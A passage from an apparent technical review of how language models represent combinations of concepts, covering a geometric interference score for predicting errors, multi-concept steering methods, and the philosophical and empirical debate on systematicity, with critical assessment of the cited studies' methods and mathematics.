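The main test of a geometric theory is whether it predicts how well a model answers questions about combinations. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angles between the parts of a combination to forecast whether a model would get the combination wrong, without running the combined input. The aim is partly practical, since a developer who can't afford to translate every test question into Russian could start with those the model is most likely to fail.

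### The compositional interference score

Compressed sensing shows that an ideal reader can recover a few active concepts from overlapping vectors, so overlap doesn't have to cause errors. But it can cause them if, as Lu and colleagues assume, activations are noisy and a language model's later layers are not ideal readers. In the skewed colour-and-shape example, where red and cube had a cosine similarity of 0.8, a reader that corrected for the overlap picked up 5/3 times as much noise.

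They also prove that if the vector used to read a concept is off by an error vector of length at most η, the reading changes by at most η times the length of the activation. When two concepts with unit vectors at an angle θ are both present at strength 1, the activation has length √(2 + 2 cos θ). This is about 1.41 if the vectors are orthogonal and 1.90 if their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the largest possible error is about a third larger in the second case.

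Their score, compositional interference (CI), is

CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σ_(j≠i) |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where S is the set of directions that represent the concepts in a combination and |S| is the number of directions. For each direction, we add up its absolute cosine similarities with all the others. CI is the largest of these sums, divided by |S|.

For example, the command "jump left twice" might have cosine similarities of 0.5 between "jump" and "left", 0.1 between "jump" and "twice", and −0.2 between "left" and "twice". The absolute similarities then sum to 0.6 for "jump", 0.7 for "left" and 0.3 for "twice", so CI is 0.7/3, or about 0.23. If "jump" and "left" had a similarity of 0.1 instead, the largest sum would be 0.3 and CI would be 0.1. With two directions, CI is half their absolute cosine similarity, which gives 0.4 for the skewed red and cube.

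Because of the absolute value, opposite vectors count as interfering as much as similar ones. This fits the argument about noise, since a similarity of −0.8 also multiplies the noise by 5/3. It fits the argument about a wrong reader less well, because opposite vectors partly cancel and leave a shorter activation.

### Why centre each cluster first?

Activations in a language model cluster by prompt type, task family and other background features. Two vectors from the same cluster share a large component, which can hide the angle between the concepts, just as shifting the colour-and-shape objects by (5, 5) made red and cube look nearly identical. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles.

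Without this step, comparisons across clusters can reverse the trend within each cluster, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose that questions about authors have scores between 0.1 and 0.2, and that accuracy falls from 20 to 10 per cent over that range. Questions about numbers have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and their accuracy falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Higher scores go with more errors within each cluster, but seem to go with fewer errors when we pool the clusters.

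Lu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.2-3B's answers to two-hop questions. The correlation between CI and a correct answer was −0.210 with centring and +0.178 without it. The forecast therefore depends on finding the right clusters. They identified this model's clusters by looking at plots, and used k-means to find clusters automatically in models from other families.

The method also needs a few results on combined inputs, because the researchers used 10 per cent of the examples to choose which layer to take the vectors from, usually one near the middle of the network.

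### Small transformers trained on SCAN

Lu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on SCAN, the set of simple commands with exact translations, using activations of 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions. Each training set had 100,000 examples and covered between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct training commands. They computed a vector for "jump" by averaging the activations at that word over the training commands that contained it. Accuracy on new commands ranged from 17 per cent, for the smallest model with the least coverage, to 99.9 per cent.

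They evaluated the forecasts by ranking a model's test commands from highest to lowest CI. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of commands so far that the model got wrong, and recall is the share of all its errors found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 if the ranking puts every error first. For a random ranking, it is expected to be about the model's failure rate.

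| Dimensions | Coverage | Failure rate | Area with CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| 12 | 4% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| 32 | 16% | 0.017 | 0.026 |

CI beat the failure rate in all 11 settings where the researchers report this comparison. They excluded models that failed almost everywhere or made hardly any errors. Among the nearly perfect models, the correlation between CI and correctness was sometimes slightly positive.

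Long commands are harder and contain more concepts, so CI might only be measuring length. When Lu and colleagues compared commands with the same number of concepts, the relationship generally remained, though it was weaker for commands with two concepts. Many of the errors on two-concept commands seemed to come from confusing operators, such as translating "jump twice" as three jumps.

The relationship might also reflect how often a command's words occurred in the training data, separately or together. CI correlated with correctness more strongly than these frequencies did in 11 of 13 settings, but the correlations were small, between −0.04 and −0.28.

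They also trained models on identical data with different random starting points and kept 75 of them. They then forecast each model's errors with its own CI ranking and with the rankings from the other 74. On average, a model's own ranking came 42nd out of 75, counting from the worst, compared with the 38th expected if its own geometry added nothing. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but another model's ranking often works about as well. Much of what CI predicts is therefore common to models trained on the same commands, so the errors may partly come from properties of the data that frequency and co-occurrence don't capture.

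### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question, such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", combines two simpler ones. Lu and colleagues computed CI from two activation vectors, one from a prompt for the author of *1984* and the other from a prompt for George Orwell's birth year. They kept a question only if the model answered both parts correctly, so any error on the two-hop question was a failure to combine them. They used 26 datasets, including some unusual combinations they built, such as doubling an artist's year of birth.

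The table gives two correlations for each model, one between CI and correctness on individual questions, and one between the overlap of whole categories and average accuracy on each dataset.

| Model | Failure rate | Area with CI | Questions | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 | −0.61 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 | −0.25 |

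CI beat the failure rate on all three models, but the correlations across datasets for OLMo and Qwen were not statistically significant. On those two models, accuracy also did not rise steadily within the 10 per cent of questions with the highest CI. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar concepts may sometimes help each other.

They also sorted Llama's questions into bins by CI and correlated each bin's score with its accuracy. The main text gives a correlation of −0.855, but the appendix gives a magnitude of 0.885 for what seems to be the same analysis. Binned correlations are much stronger than the −0.210 for individual questions because averaging removes most of the scatter. For individual questions, CI accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in correctness. It is therefore better suited to choosing a difficult test set than to predicting whether Llama will answer a particular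 question correctly.

### Facts in other languages

Lu and colleagues treated a question such as "la capital de España es" as a combination of a fact and a language. They represented the fact by the model's activation on the English version of the question. For the language, they ran the model on 1,200 passages of ordinary text and kept enough principal directions to capture 99 per cent of the activations' strength. They therefore represented Spanish as a subspace with many directions rather than a single vector.

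These directions are orthogonal to one another, so only the fact can overlap with several of them. If there are r language directions b₁ to bᵣ and the fact's vector is a, the formula reduces to

CI = (|cos(a, b₁)| + … + |cos(a, bᵣ)|) / (r + 1)

This sum depends on the choice of axes as well as on the subspace, so CI does not measure only the angle between a fact and a language. For example, if a fact lies entirely inside a two-dimensional language subspace, CI is 1/3 when the fact lies along one axis and about 0.47 when it lies halfway between the two.

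The table gives the area with CI, then the failure rate. The last column gives the correlation between CI and accuracy across 20 topics, such as national capitals, each represented by its own subspace.

| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Topics, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.650 / 0.587 | 0.663 / 0.588 | 0.226 / 0.237 | −0.06 |
| Dutch | 0.419 / 0.219 | 0.380 / 0.316 | 0.242 / 0.217 | −0.48 |
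| French | 0.494 / 0.349 | 0.531 / 0.411 | 0.252 / 0.171 | −0.34 |
| Hungarian | 0.659 / 0.541 | 0.526 / 0.422 | 0.708 / 0.632 | −0.50 |
| Japanese | 0.697 / 0.610 | 0.412 / 0.398 | 0.372 / 0.309 | −0.26 |
| Korean | 0.769 / 0.710 | 0.635 / 0.528 | 0.550 / 0.422 | −0.51 |
| Russian | 0.495 / 0.331 | 0.870 / 0.717 | 0.575 / 0.400 | −0.07 |
| Spanish | 0.509 / 0.326 | 0.607 / 0.472 | 0.349 / 0.243 | −0.45 |
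| Ukrainian | 0.667 / 0.600 | 0.751 / 0.581 | 0.568 / 0.420 | −0.68 |
| Vietnamese | 0.715 / 0.628 | 0.903 / 0.829 | 0.713 / 0.567 | +0.11 |

CI beat the failure rate in 29 of the 30 cases. The exception is Chinese on Qwen, and the small lead for Japanese on Llama-2-7B is not statistically significant. Qwen was trained on a lot of Chinese, so it may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with the Chinese language, which would make the angle between the two irrelevant. Lu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

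The results for whole topics are less consistent. The table in Lu and colleagues' paper, which this report uses, shows almost no relationship for Russian and Chinese and a slightly positive one for Vietnamese. Only the correlations for Dutch, Spanish, Hungarian, Ukrainian and Korean are statistically significant. However, Lu and colleagues describe the correlations as negative in every language and strongest for Japanese, Russian and Korean.

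### Does interference cause the errors?

Lu and colleagues never changed a model's activations, so their results are correlational. A third factor could produce both the overlap and the errors. For example, a model that has seen little text about a topic may represent it with poorly separated vectors and also answer questions about it badly, without the overlap causing the errors. Comparing questions within one model or one language rules out some of these factors, but not those that vary from question to question.

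To test whether overlap causes the errors, an experiment would have to change the overlap and leave everything else alone. Researchers could take questions that a model gets wrong and, at a middle layer, remove the component that the two concepts share. If interference causes the errors, some wrong answers should become right. Adding overlap to questions that the model gets right should make some of those answers wrong, while equally large changes in unrelated directions should do little. The model should also still answer each part correctly by itself after the edit. Otherwise the edit has damaged a concept rather than only separating it from the other.

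Moving a vector after training could itself cause errors, because the later layers learned to use the original directions. To avoid this, one could train pairs of SCAN models on the same data, penalise overlap between chosen concepts in one model of each pair, and compare the two models' errors on combinations of those concepts. Miller and colleagues applied a similar penalty to an autoencoder, but their name-swapping test didn't require the model to combine anything.

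### Steering several concepts at once

Steering is already an intervention, because it changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Adding vectors for several concepts also adds their overlap to the activation. Suppose the vectors for a formal tone and the topic of law overlap as the skewed vectors for red and cube do, with the tone at (1, 0) and law at (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of their sum with each vector is 1.8, so both attributes come out 80 per cent stronger than with either vector alone. If we steer towards a casual tone instead, at (−1, 0), both dot products fall to 0.2, so each vector cancels most of the other's effect.

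*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by giving each attribute a separate subspace. The method starts from average activations for each attribute and first finds a subspace that the attributes share. Then, for each attribute in turn, it subtracts the parts in the shared subspace and in the subspaces assigned to earlier attributes, and keeps the main directions of what is left. More complex attributes get more dimensions. In the example, if there is no shared subspace and tone comes first, law keeps only its second coordinate, (0, 0.6). The sum with "formal" is then (1, 0.6), which has exactly the intended amount of formality. Starting with law would give a different result, because the first attribute keeps the overlap. The shared subspace reduces this dependence on order because common features are removed before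 the remaining directions are assigned to individual attributes.

*ORBIT* (2026) rotates activations instead of adding to them. It prepares a plane for each attribute, and at every token it weights the attributes by how far the current activation is from expressing them. It combines the weighted attributes into one target direction and rotates the activation towards that direction. The rotation happens only inside the joint subspace of the active attributes, so the activation's length and its components outside that subspace stay the same. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses a linear map plus a shift to orthogonalize correlated steering vectors, such as those for coordination and power, before applying them. The map takes little compute because it needs to act only on the span of the steering vectors.

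### A predicted limit on adding directions

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that adding too many directions from a sparse autoencoder must fail, even if each of them works alone. The sum of the chosen features' directions usually has a nonzero dot product with the directions of other features. When that dot product exceeds a threshold, an unwanted feature becomes active.

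For concepts that occupy subspaces, Zhou measures overlap by principal angles. If the columns of matrices Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles, so the largest singular value corresponds to the smallest angle. For example, a floor and a wall share one line, so their smallest principal angle is 0 degrees. Their other principal angle is 90 degrees, so the singular values are 1 and 0.

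If a and b are the vectors of two concepts and d is a random unit vector in n dimensions, the expected squared leak onto d is

(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2 a · b) / n

Concepts that point in similar directions have a longer sum, so they leak more. Zhou's formula overstates this effect because it divides the last term by about √n instead of n. With 4,096 dimensions, this makes the term about 64 times too large.

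Leaks can be positive or negative, and in a purely linear system they would tend to cancel. Many autoencoders, however, apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the positive leaks accumulate. Zhou calls this a ratchet. If leaks have mean zero and standard deviation σ, their mean after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Zhou also claims that random variation in how concepts align makes the average leak larger, but the proof drops a minus sign. The average leak grows with the square root of the variance, and the square root is concave, so if the variance fluctuates around the same average, the average leak gets smaller.

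The predicted threshold has a similar problem. Let γ be the number of added directions divided by the number of dimensions, and δ the size of the whole dictionary divided by the number of dimensions. The appendix gives the condition for safe addition as

√γ + √(2(δ − γ) log(e / ((δ − γ)√(2π)))) ≤ 1

Zhou's autoencoder has 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, so δ = 8. The logarithm is then negative for every possible γ, and the second square root is not a real number. The version in the main text puts δ − γ in the numerator of the logarithm, which makes the left side greater than 5 for every γ. Neither version gives a threshold for the dictionary Zhou tested. The underlying requirement is too strict, because the sum must have no positive dot product with any unwanted direction, while a real autoencoder can tolerate small positive dot products. With eight random directions per dimension,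 almost certainly no vector meets this requirement, even for a single concept.

The experiment used Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that reads both images and text, and about 500 features that Zhou matched to attributes of CLEVR objects. Zhou added randomly chosen features together and measured how much their sum projected onto other features. This interference grew with the number of features added, and grew sooner than theory predicts for random directions. Related features, such as two colours, had cosine similarities of about 0.15, roughly ten times the typical value for random directions in a space of the same dimension. This supports the claim that related features interfere more than random ones. Zhou measured only vector projections, though, and didn't show that the model's answers got worse at any particular number of features.

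### Why one vector works on some inputs and not others

Even when steering with a single concept, the same vector can change the answer to one prompt and do nothing to another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to overlap between concepts. For each prompt, they define the axis of a cylinder as the difference between the prompt's activation and that of a version that asks for the concept. A steering vector estimated from many other prompts has one component along this axis and another perpendicular to it. According to the hypothesis, movement along the axis brings in the concept, while the perpendicular component can help or hinder, depending on its direction.

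The difference vector alone doesn't determine which sideways directions help. For example, three unit vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ that are 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so a₁ = −a₂ − a₃. A difference equal to a₁ could mean that the first concept has increased or that the other two have decreased. This ambiguity is unavoidable when there are more concept directions than dimensions.

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with another language model judging the outputs. They gradually removed the sideways component from each steering vector. When more of it remained, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text became incoherent sooner. Removing it completely gave the most stable outputs. Because the experiment changed the sideways component directly, it shows that this component affects the output.

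Another test measured the correlation, across pairs of prompts, between the similarity of their difference vectors and the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. It was −0.034, which is not significant, so prompts with similar difference vectors did not tend to respond similarly to steering. The hypothesis predicts this, but random variation in the outputs or errors by the judge could also explain it.

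The evidence for the cylinder itself comes from steering vectors that the researchers optimised for single prompts. They mapped how well different points around the axis produced the target text. Some sides were favourable and others unfavourable, and these regions stayed in about the same place along the axis. A simple slope across the plane would also produce a favourable side and an unfavourable one, so this pattern does not require the full theory. If the theory is right, steering with several concepts would be harder to predict, because the vector for a second concept could lie on the favourable side for one prompt and the unfavourable side for another.

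### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's behaviour can single out one steering vector as the right one. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the scores of the output tokens by approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how each score responds to each coordinate. If J maps some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then

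J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The proof works only if there are directions to which J doesn't respond. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so J could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice it doesn't, because activations from 200 prompts varied substantially along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But with one activation per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can't vary along more than 199 dimensions. Adding a direction along which activations rarely vary may also still affect the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they haven't shown that these are the directions to which J doesn't respond.

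They then steered both models towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and added a random unit vector orthogonal to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the outputs for each trait. With 10 random vectors per trait, the scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2, and the highest was 0.29.

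They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment on Llama, the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the classifier scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Either the vectors differ mainly in directions that don't affect sentiment, or neither vector changed the sentiment much.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath added an orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector, Qwen's output token scores moved 85 to 105 per cent as much as they had under steering, and Llama's moved 54 to 84 per cent as much. The outputs were therefore far from identical, even if the classifiers detected little change in the trait.

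The paper emphasizes that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the scores more than adding a vector to it did. But replacement also moves the activation further, by √2 times the vector's length, so we would expect the ratio of the added vector's effect to the replacement's to be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence that it responds less to the added directions. The experiments support the conclusion that several vectors can produce the same amount of a trait while changing the output in other ways, which is weaker than the theorem.

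Even this weaker conclusion matters for methods that make steering vectors orthogonal. Add a third coordinate, which the later layers ignore, to the vectors for a formal tone and for law:

formal = (1, 0, 1), law = (0.8, 0.6, −0.8)

Their dot product is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so they are now orthogonal, but their effects on the output overlap as much as before. The angles in CI have the same weakness, because activations may also contain components that later layers ignore. One could instead compare Jv and Jw, the changes that vectors v and w cause in the output, but J differs between prompts.

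## Do language models combine meanings systematically?

Angles between concept vectors help predict some errors, but they don't show whether a model that handles one combination can also handle recombinations of the same concepts. This ability is called systematicity, and the debate about it began with the question of whether neural networks could explain how human minds work.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

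In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used an argument from systematicity to criticise connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks.

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why these abilities come together.
3. A symbol system explains it, because it builds both thoughts from the same symbols by the same rule.
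4. A network of nodes with weighted connections does not explain it, because someone could build a network that represents "John loves Mary" but cannot represent "Mary loves John".
5. Neural networks therefore don't explain human thought, unless they do so by implementing a symbol system.

In *Systematicity redux* (2009), McLaughlin describes the result as a dilemma for connectionism. Networks are inadequate as a theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematicity, but they are not an alternative to a symbol system if they explain it by implementing one. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the internal states of a network that implements a symbol system would be "irrelevant for psychological theory", just as a computer's wiring doesn't matter for understanding its software.

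For humans, systematicity is a premise of the argument. For language models, it is what we want to find out.

The claim that symbol systems explain systematicity is also open to dispute. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) revives an objection by Aizawa, who argued that compositional representations don't guarantee any systematic abilities. Suppose a symbol system has only one rule, which allows "John" or "Bill" before "loves" and "Mary" or "Jane" after it. The meaning of each sentence depends on its parts and their order, but the system cannot form "Mary loves John". To get systematicity, we must also assume that any name can go in either place. A network likewise needs some further assumption about its wiring or training.

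*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) similarly accepts that neural networks can be compositional and systematic, but argues that this doesn't come easily to them, so we should expect some difficulties. Experiments are needed to determine how serious those difficulties are.

### Does a vector have to contain its parts?

Smolensky's tensor products were one of the first replies to the systematicity challenge. The same operation can bind John to the role of lover or beloved, so a network that uses it can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this does not explain systematicity in the way a symbol system does. In a symbol system, writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", so that symbol is present and can affect later processing, whereas the table of products has no separate entry for John.

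Van Gelder, also in 1990, distinguished wholes that contain their parts from wholes from which the parts can be recovered. A written sentence is of the first kind, since it contains its words. For an example of the second kind, let John be 1 and Mary be 3, and represent "a loves b" by the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. "John loves Mary" is then 2 × 27 = 54, and "Mary loves John" is 8 × 3 = 24. Neither number contains a 1 or a 3, but anyone can recover the lover by counting how many times the number can be divided by 2, and the beloved by doing the same with 3. Van Gelder held that a representation of this kind can be compositional too, if general and reliable procedures exist for building the whole and for recovering the parts.

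The geometric findings are mainly relevant to van Gelder's reply. Projection recovers the colour of a red cube from a single vector, which has no separate symbol for "red". Interventions show that the recovered parts can also affect what the model does. For example, when Guerner and colleagues swapped the grammatical number component of an activation, the model changed the form of the verb. This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin's worry that parts that are not separately present cannot cause anything.

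Transformers also have something closer to containment, because they keep a vector for every token, such as "Alice" and "France" in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. However, each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into these vectors, so they are not fixed symbols.

Systematicity requires the same procedures to work for new wholes as well as familiar ones, so recovering the parts of familiar wholes doesn't establish it. In CLIP, for instance, probes could recover which colour went with which shape, but Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule that predicted the vectors of new combinations. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) had already criticised many of the networks offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn because it was unclear whether they met the challenge.

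### Early tests on sentences and phrases

*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a classifier could recover who did what from a sentence's vector. Given the vector, a noun and a verb, the classifier had to predict whether the noun named the one performing the action. For "professor" and "help", the correct answer is yes for both "The professor helped the student" and "The student was helped by the professor", despite the different word order. In a second task, the classifier had to predict whether a given verb was negated.

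The researchers generated the sentences by computer to remove statistical clues, and tested the classifier on pairs of nouns and verbs that it had not seen together. As a check, they included vectors that average a sentence's words and so cannot record their order. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50. All the other encoders are recurrent networks from before the transformer became standard.

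| Sentence vectors | Which word comes first | Who performs the action | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The recurrent networks captured word order well but captured little about who did what. InferSent scored at chance on who did what, although its training task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, should require that information. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the good results on negation came from a shortcut, linking "not" to the next verb.

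In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig tested the other half of van Gelder's condition, whether a general procedure can build the whole from its parts. They split 823,000 English phrases in two and tried to predict the vector of each phrase from those of its halves. They compared several formulas on BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, all small language models from 2018 to 2021. In most cases the best was

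r(phrase) ≈ α₁ r(left part) + α₂ r(right part) + β

with the same two weights and the same vector β for every phrase. For BERT, the weights were 12 and 20, so the vector for "green eggs and ham" is approximately 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the one for "and ham", plus β. Only the direction of the result matters, because they compared vectors by cosine similarity. A small neural network usually predicted the phrases less well than this formula.

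The formula's average fit doesn't show whether a model distinguishes phrases whose meaning comes from their parts, such as "railroad monopoly", from idioms, such as "gravy train". If a model represents this difference, the formula should work less well for idioms. To test this, Liu and Neubig compared the formula's accuracy on 1,001 phrases with three annotators' ratings of how far each phrase's meaning comes from its parts.

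The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, depending on the model and the method of extracting the vector. RoBERTa had the highest, but even that accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the rankings. The vectors also did not show which part of a phrase contributes more to its meaning. For example, RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas". On such comparisons, the models matched the annotators' judgements 44 to 53 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Given an idiom and an ordinary phrase with the same grammar, the best model identified the idiom 60 per cent of the time.

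The formula's success may partly come from how Liu and Neubig extracted the vectors. In half of their tests, they used the average of a phrase's token vectors as the phrase's vector. Unless context changes the token vectors a lot, this average is close to a weighted sum of the averages for the phrase's two halves, whether or not the model represents the phrase's meaning.

### Phrase tests on newer models

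Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, repeated this kind of test with commercial embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. They measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors for 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore" and "toothache". Ridge regression fits a linear map from the vectors of a compound's two parts to the compound's vector.

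| Model | Sum of the parts | Product of coordinates | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | −0.038 | 0.922 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | −0.042 | 0.914 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.001 | 0.767 |
| BERT | 0.891 | −0.610 | 0.932 |

BERT's high scores are misleading, because even unrelated compounds have similar vectors in BERT. In the three newer models, the sum of the word vectors was much closer to the matching compound's vector than random compounds' vectors were to each other. At least in the Google and Mistral models, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was also nearly as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was.

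These results show that addition is a good approximation but a weak test of combined meaning. "Boathouse" and "houseboat" have the same parts, so addition gives them the same vector, though one is a building and the other a boat. The random baseline pairs, such as "bookstore" and "seashell", usually share no word. A model that treated a compound as an unordered pair of words would therefore also beat the baseline.

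Nagar and colleagues then invented 10,000 compounds, including "zoodough" and "widowrise". With Mistral, addition predicted these slightly better than it predicted real compounds, with an average similarity of 0.862 compared with 0.854. This is evidence that the approximation extends to words absent from training. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data, because all these models were trained on text, from which they could have learned a general way to represent compounds. Separating the two explanations would require testing an untrained model with the same architecture.

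Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether adding concept vectors could predict the vectors of whole sentences. They used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" mentions a genre, a theatre and a location. The requests contained 90 combinations of concepts, and they averaged the sentence vectors for each combination. To predict each average, they estimated one vector per concept from the other 89 combinations, then added the vectors for the concepts in the combination they had left out.

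The table compares correct labels with shuffled ones. The last column shows how often the right combination was among the five closest to the prediction.

| Model | Cosine similarity, correct / shuffled | Top five, correct / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 / 0.487 | 59% / 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 / 0.494 | 57% / 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 / 0.815 | 52% / 5% |

Addition therefore predicts much of what distinguishes these combinations, but it misses the top five in over 40 per cent of cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that some failures come from the labels, since the name of a theatre can also reveal its location. The combinations are new to the formula, but the models' training data may have included many requests of the same kind, so the test does not show that the models can represent an unfamiliar combination.

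Guo and colleagues also followed BERT through its training and concluded that additive structure emerges as the model learns, because correct labels gave hardly any advantage in cosine similarity before training but a clear one afterwards. However, the right combination was in the top five 44 per cent of the time both before training and after a million steps, and between 48 and 55 per cent of the time at other stages. Layers with random weights apparently preserve enough information about the words in a sentence to produce this result. Much of what looks like composition may therefore come from the same words being present, which is also all that averaged word vectors record.

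### Homomorphism error

An and Du related the geometry to how well a model handles new combinations, which none of these phrase tests does. They trained small transformers on commands similar to those in SCAN. Their measure, homomorphism error, is the average squared distance between the model's vector for an expression and the vector that a fitted operation predicts from its parts. A low error is supposed to mean that the model builds its representations by a consistent rule. An and Du measured it separately for modifiers, as in "jump twice", and for sequences, as in "look then walk".

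In the main experiment, the training commands contained up to two verbs, and the researchers inserted 0 to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", at random positions. The test commands contained 5 to 12 verbs and no meaningless words, so the new combinations were mainly longer ones. As the researchers inserted more meaningless words in training, the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47 to 42 per cent.

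An and Du fitted a curve to accuracy against homomorphism error and obtained an R² of 0.73. The curve accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in average accuracy between noise levels, but average accuracy varied by only about 5 percentage points in total. The curve was quadratic or cubic, so it could follow a few points closely. The noise could also have affected error and accuracy independently. When the researchers changed the number of layers instead, neither the error nor the accuracy changed much.

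They then trained models with an added penalty on the modifier error and compared them with ordinary models that had the same random starting points and noise. The penalty reduced the error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and improved accuracy on the test commands (p = 0.023). The text doesn't give the size of the accuracy gain, and the p-value doesn't measure it. For comparison, undoing all the harm from the noise would add about 5 percentage points.

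The experiment shows that the penalty helped. It doesn't show that the models became more compositional, because of how An and Du define the vector of a modified expression:

rep(jump twice) = ½ (rep(jump) + rep(twice))

The operation that must predict this vector receives rep(jump) and rep(twice) as inputs, so it can succeed perfectly by averaging them, whatever their values. If rep(jump) is (2, 0) and rep(twice) is (0, 4), the target is (1, 2), even in an untrained network that has learned nothing about what "twice" means. The sequence error has the same problem, since its target is the average of the two parts.

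The measure therefore captures how well a fitted operation approximates an average. The error depends on the kind of operation, since a linear map can average exactly but a purely bilinear one cannot. An and Du report the mean error over linear maps, bilinear maps and small neural networks. The error also depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling every vector quadruples it even if the relative error stays the same. It may also depend on how much the vectors for "jump" and "twice" vary between commands. Random noise words probably increase this variation, which would explain why the error rises with the noise.

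The penalty could also have worked by making the activations smaller or less sensitive to irrelevant words. Either change would be a real benefit without being a better rule for combining meanings. It would be more informative to predict the activation at "twice" in "jump twice" from the vectors that "jump" and "twice" have in other commands. A transformer can move information about "jump" into that activation, so averaging the inputs would no longer guarantee success.

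### Two-hop questions with and without the intermediate step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked inside large language models for the steps of a combination. They used tasks of the form g(f(x)). If x is the film *Cape Fear*, f gives its director, Martin Scorsese, and g gives his year of birth, 1942. Other tasks included finding the opposite of a word and translating that opposite into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompt contained ten solved examples, each showing only the input and the final answer.

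They first measured the compositionality gap, a term from a 2022 study of GPT-3. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong, out of those whose two steps it can do separately. On a sample of four tasks, the gap was smaller for larger models and for reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
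| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasoning) | 49% → 18% |

Size had diminishing returns, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

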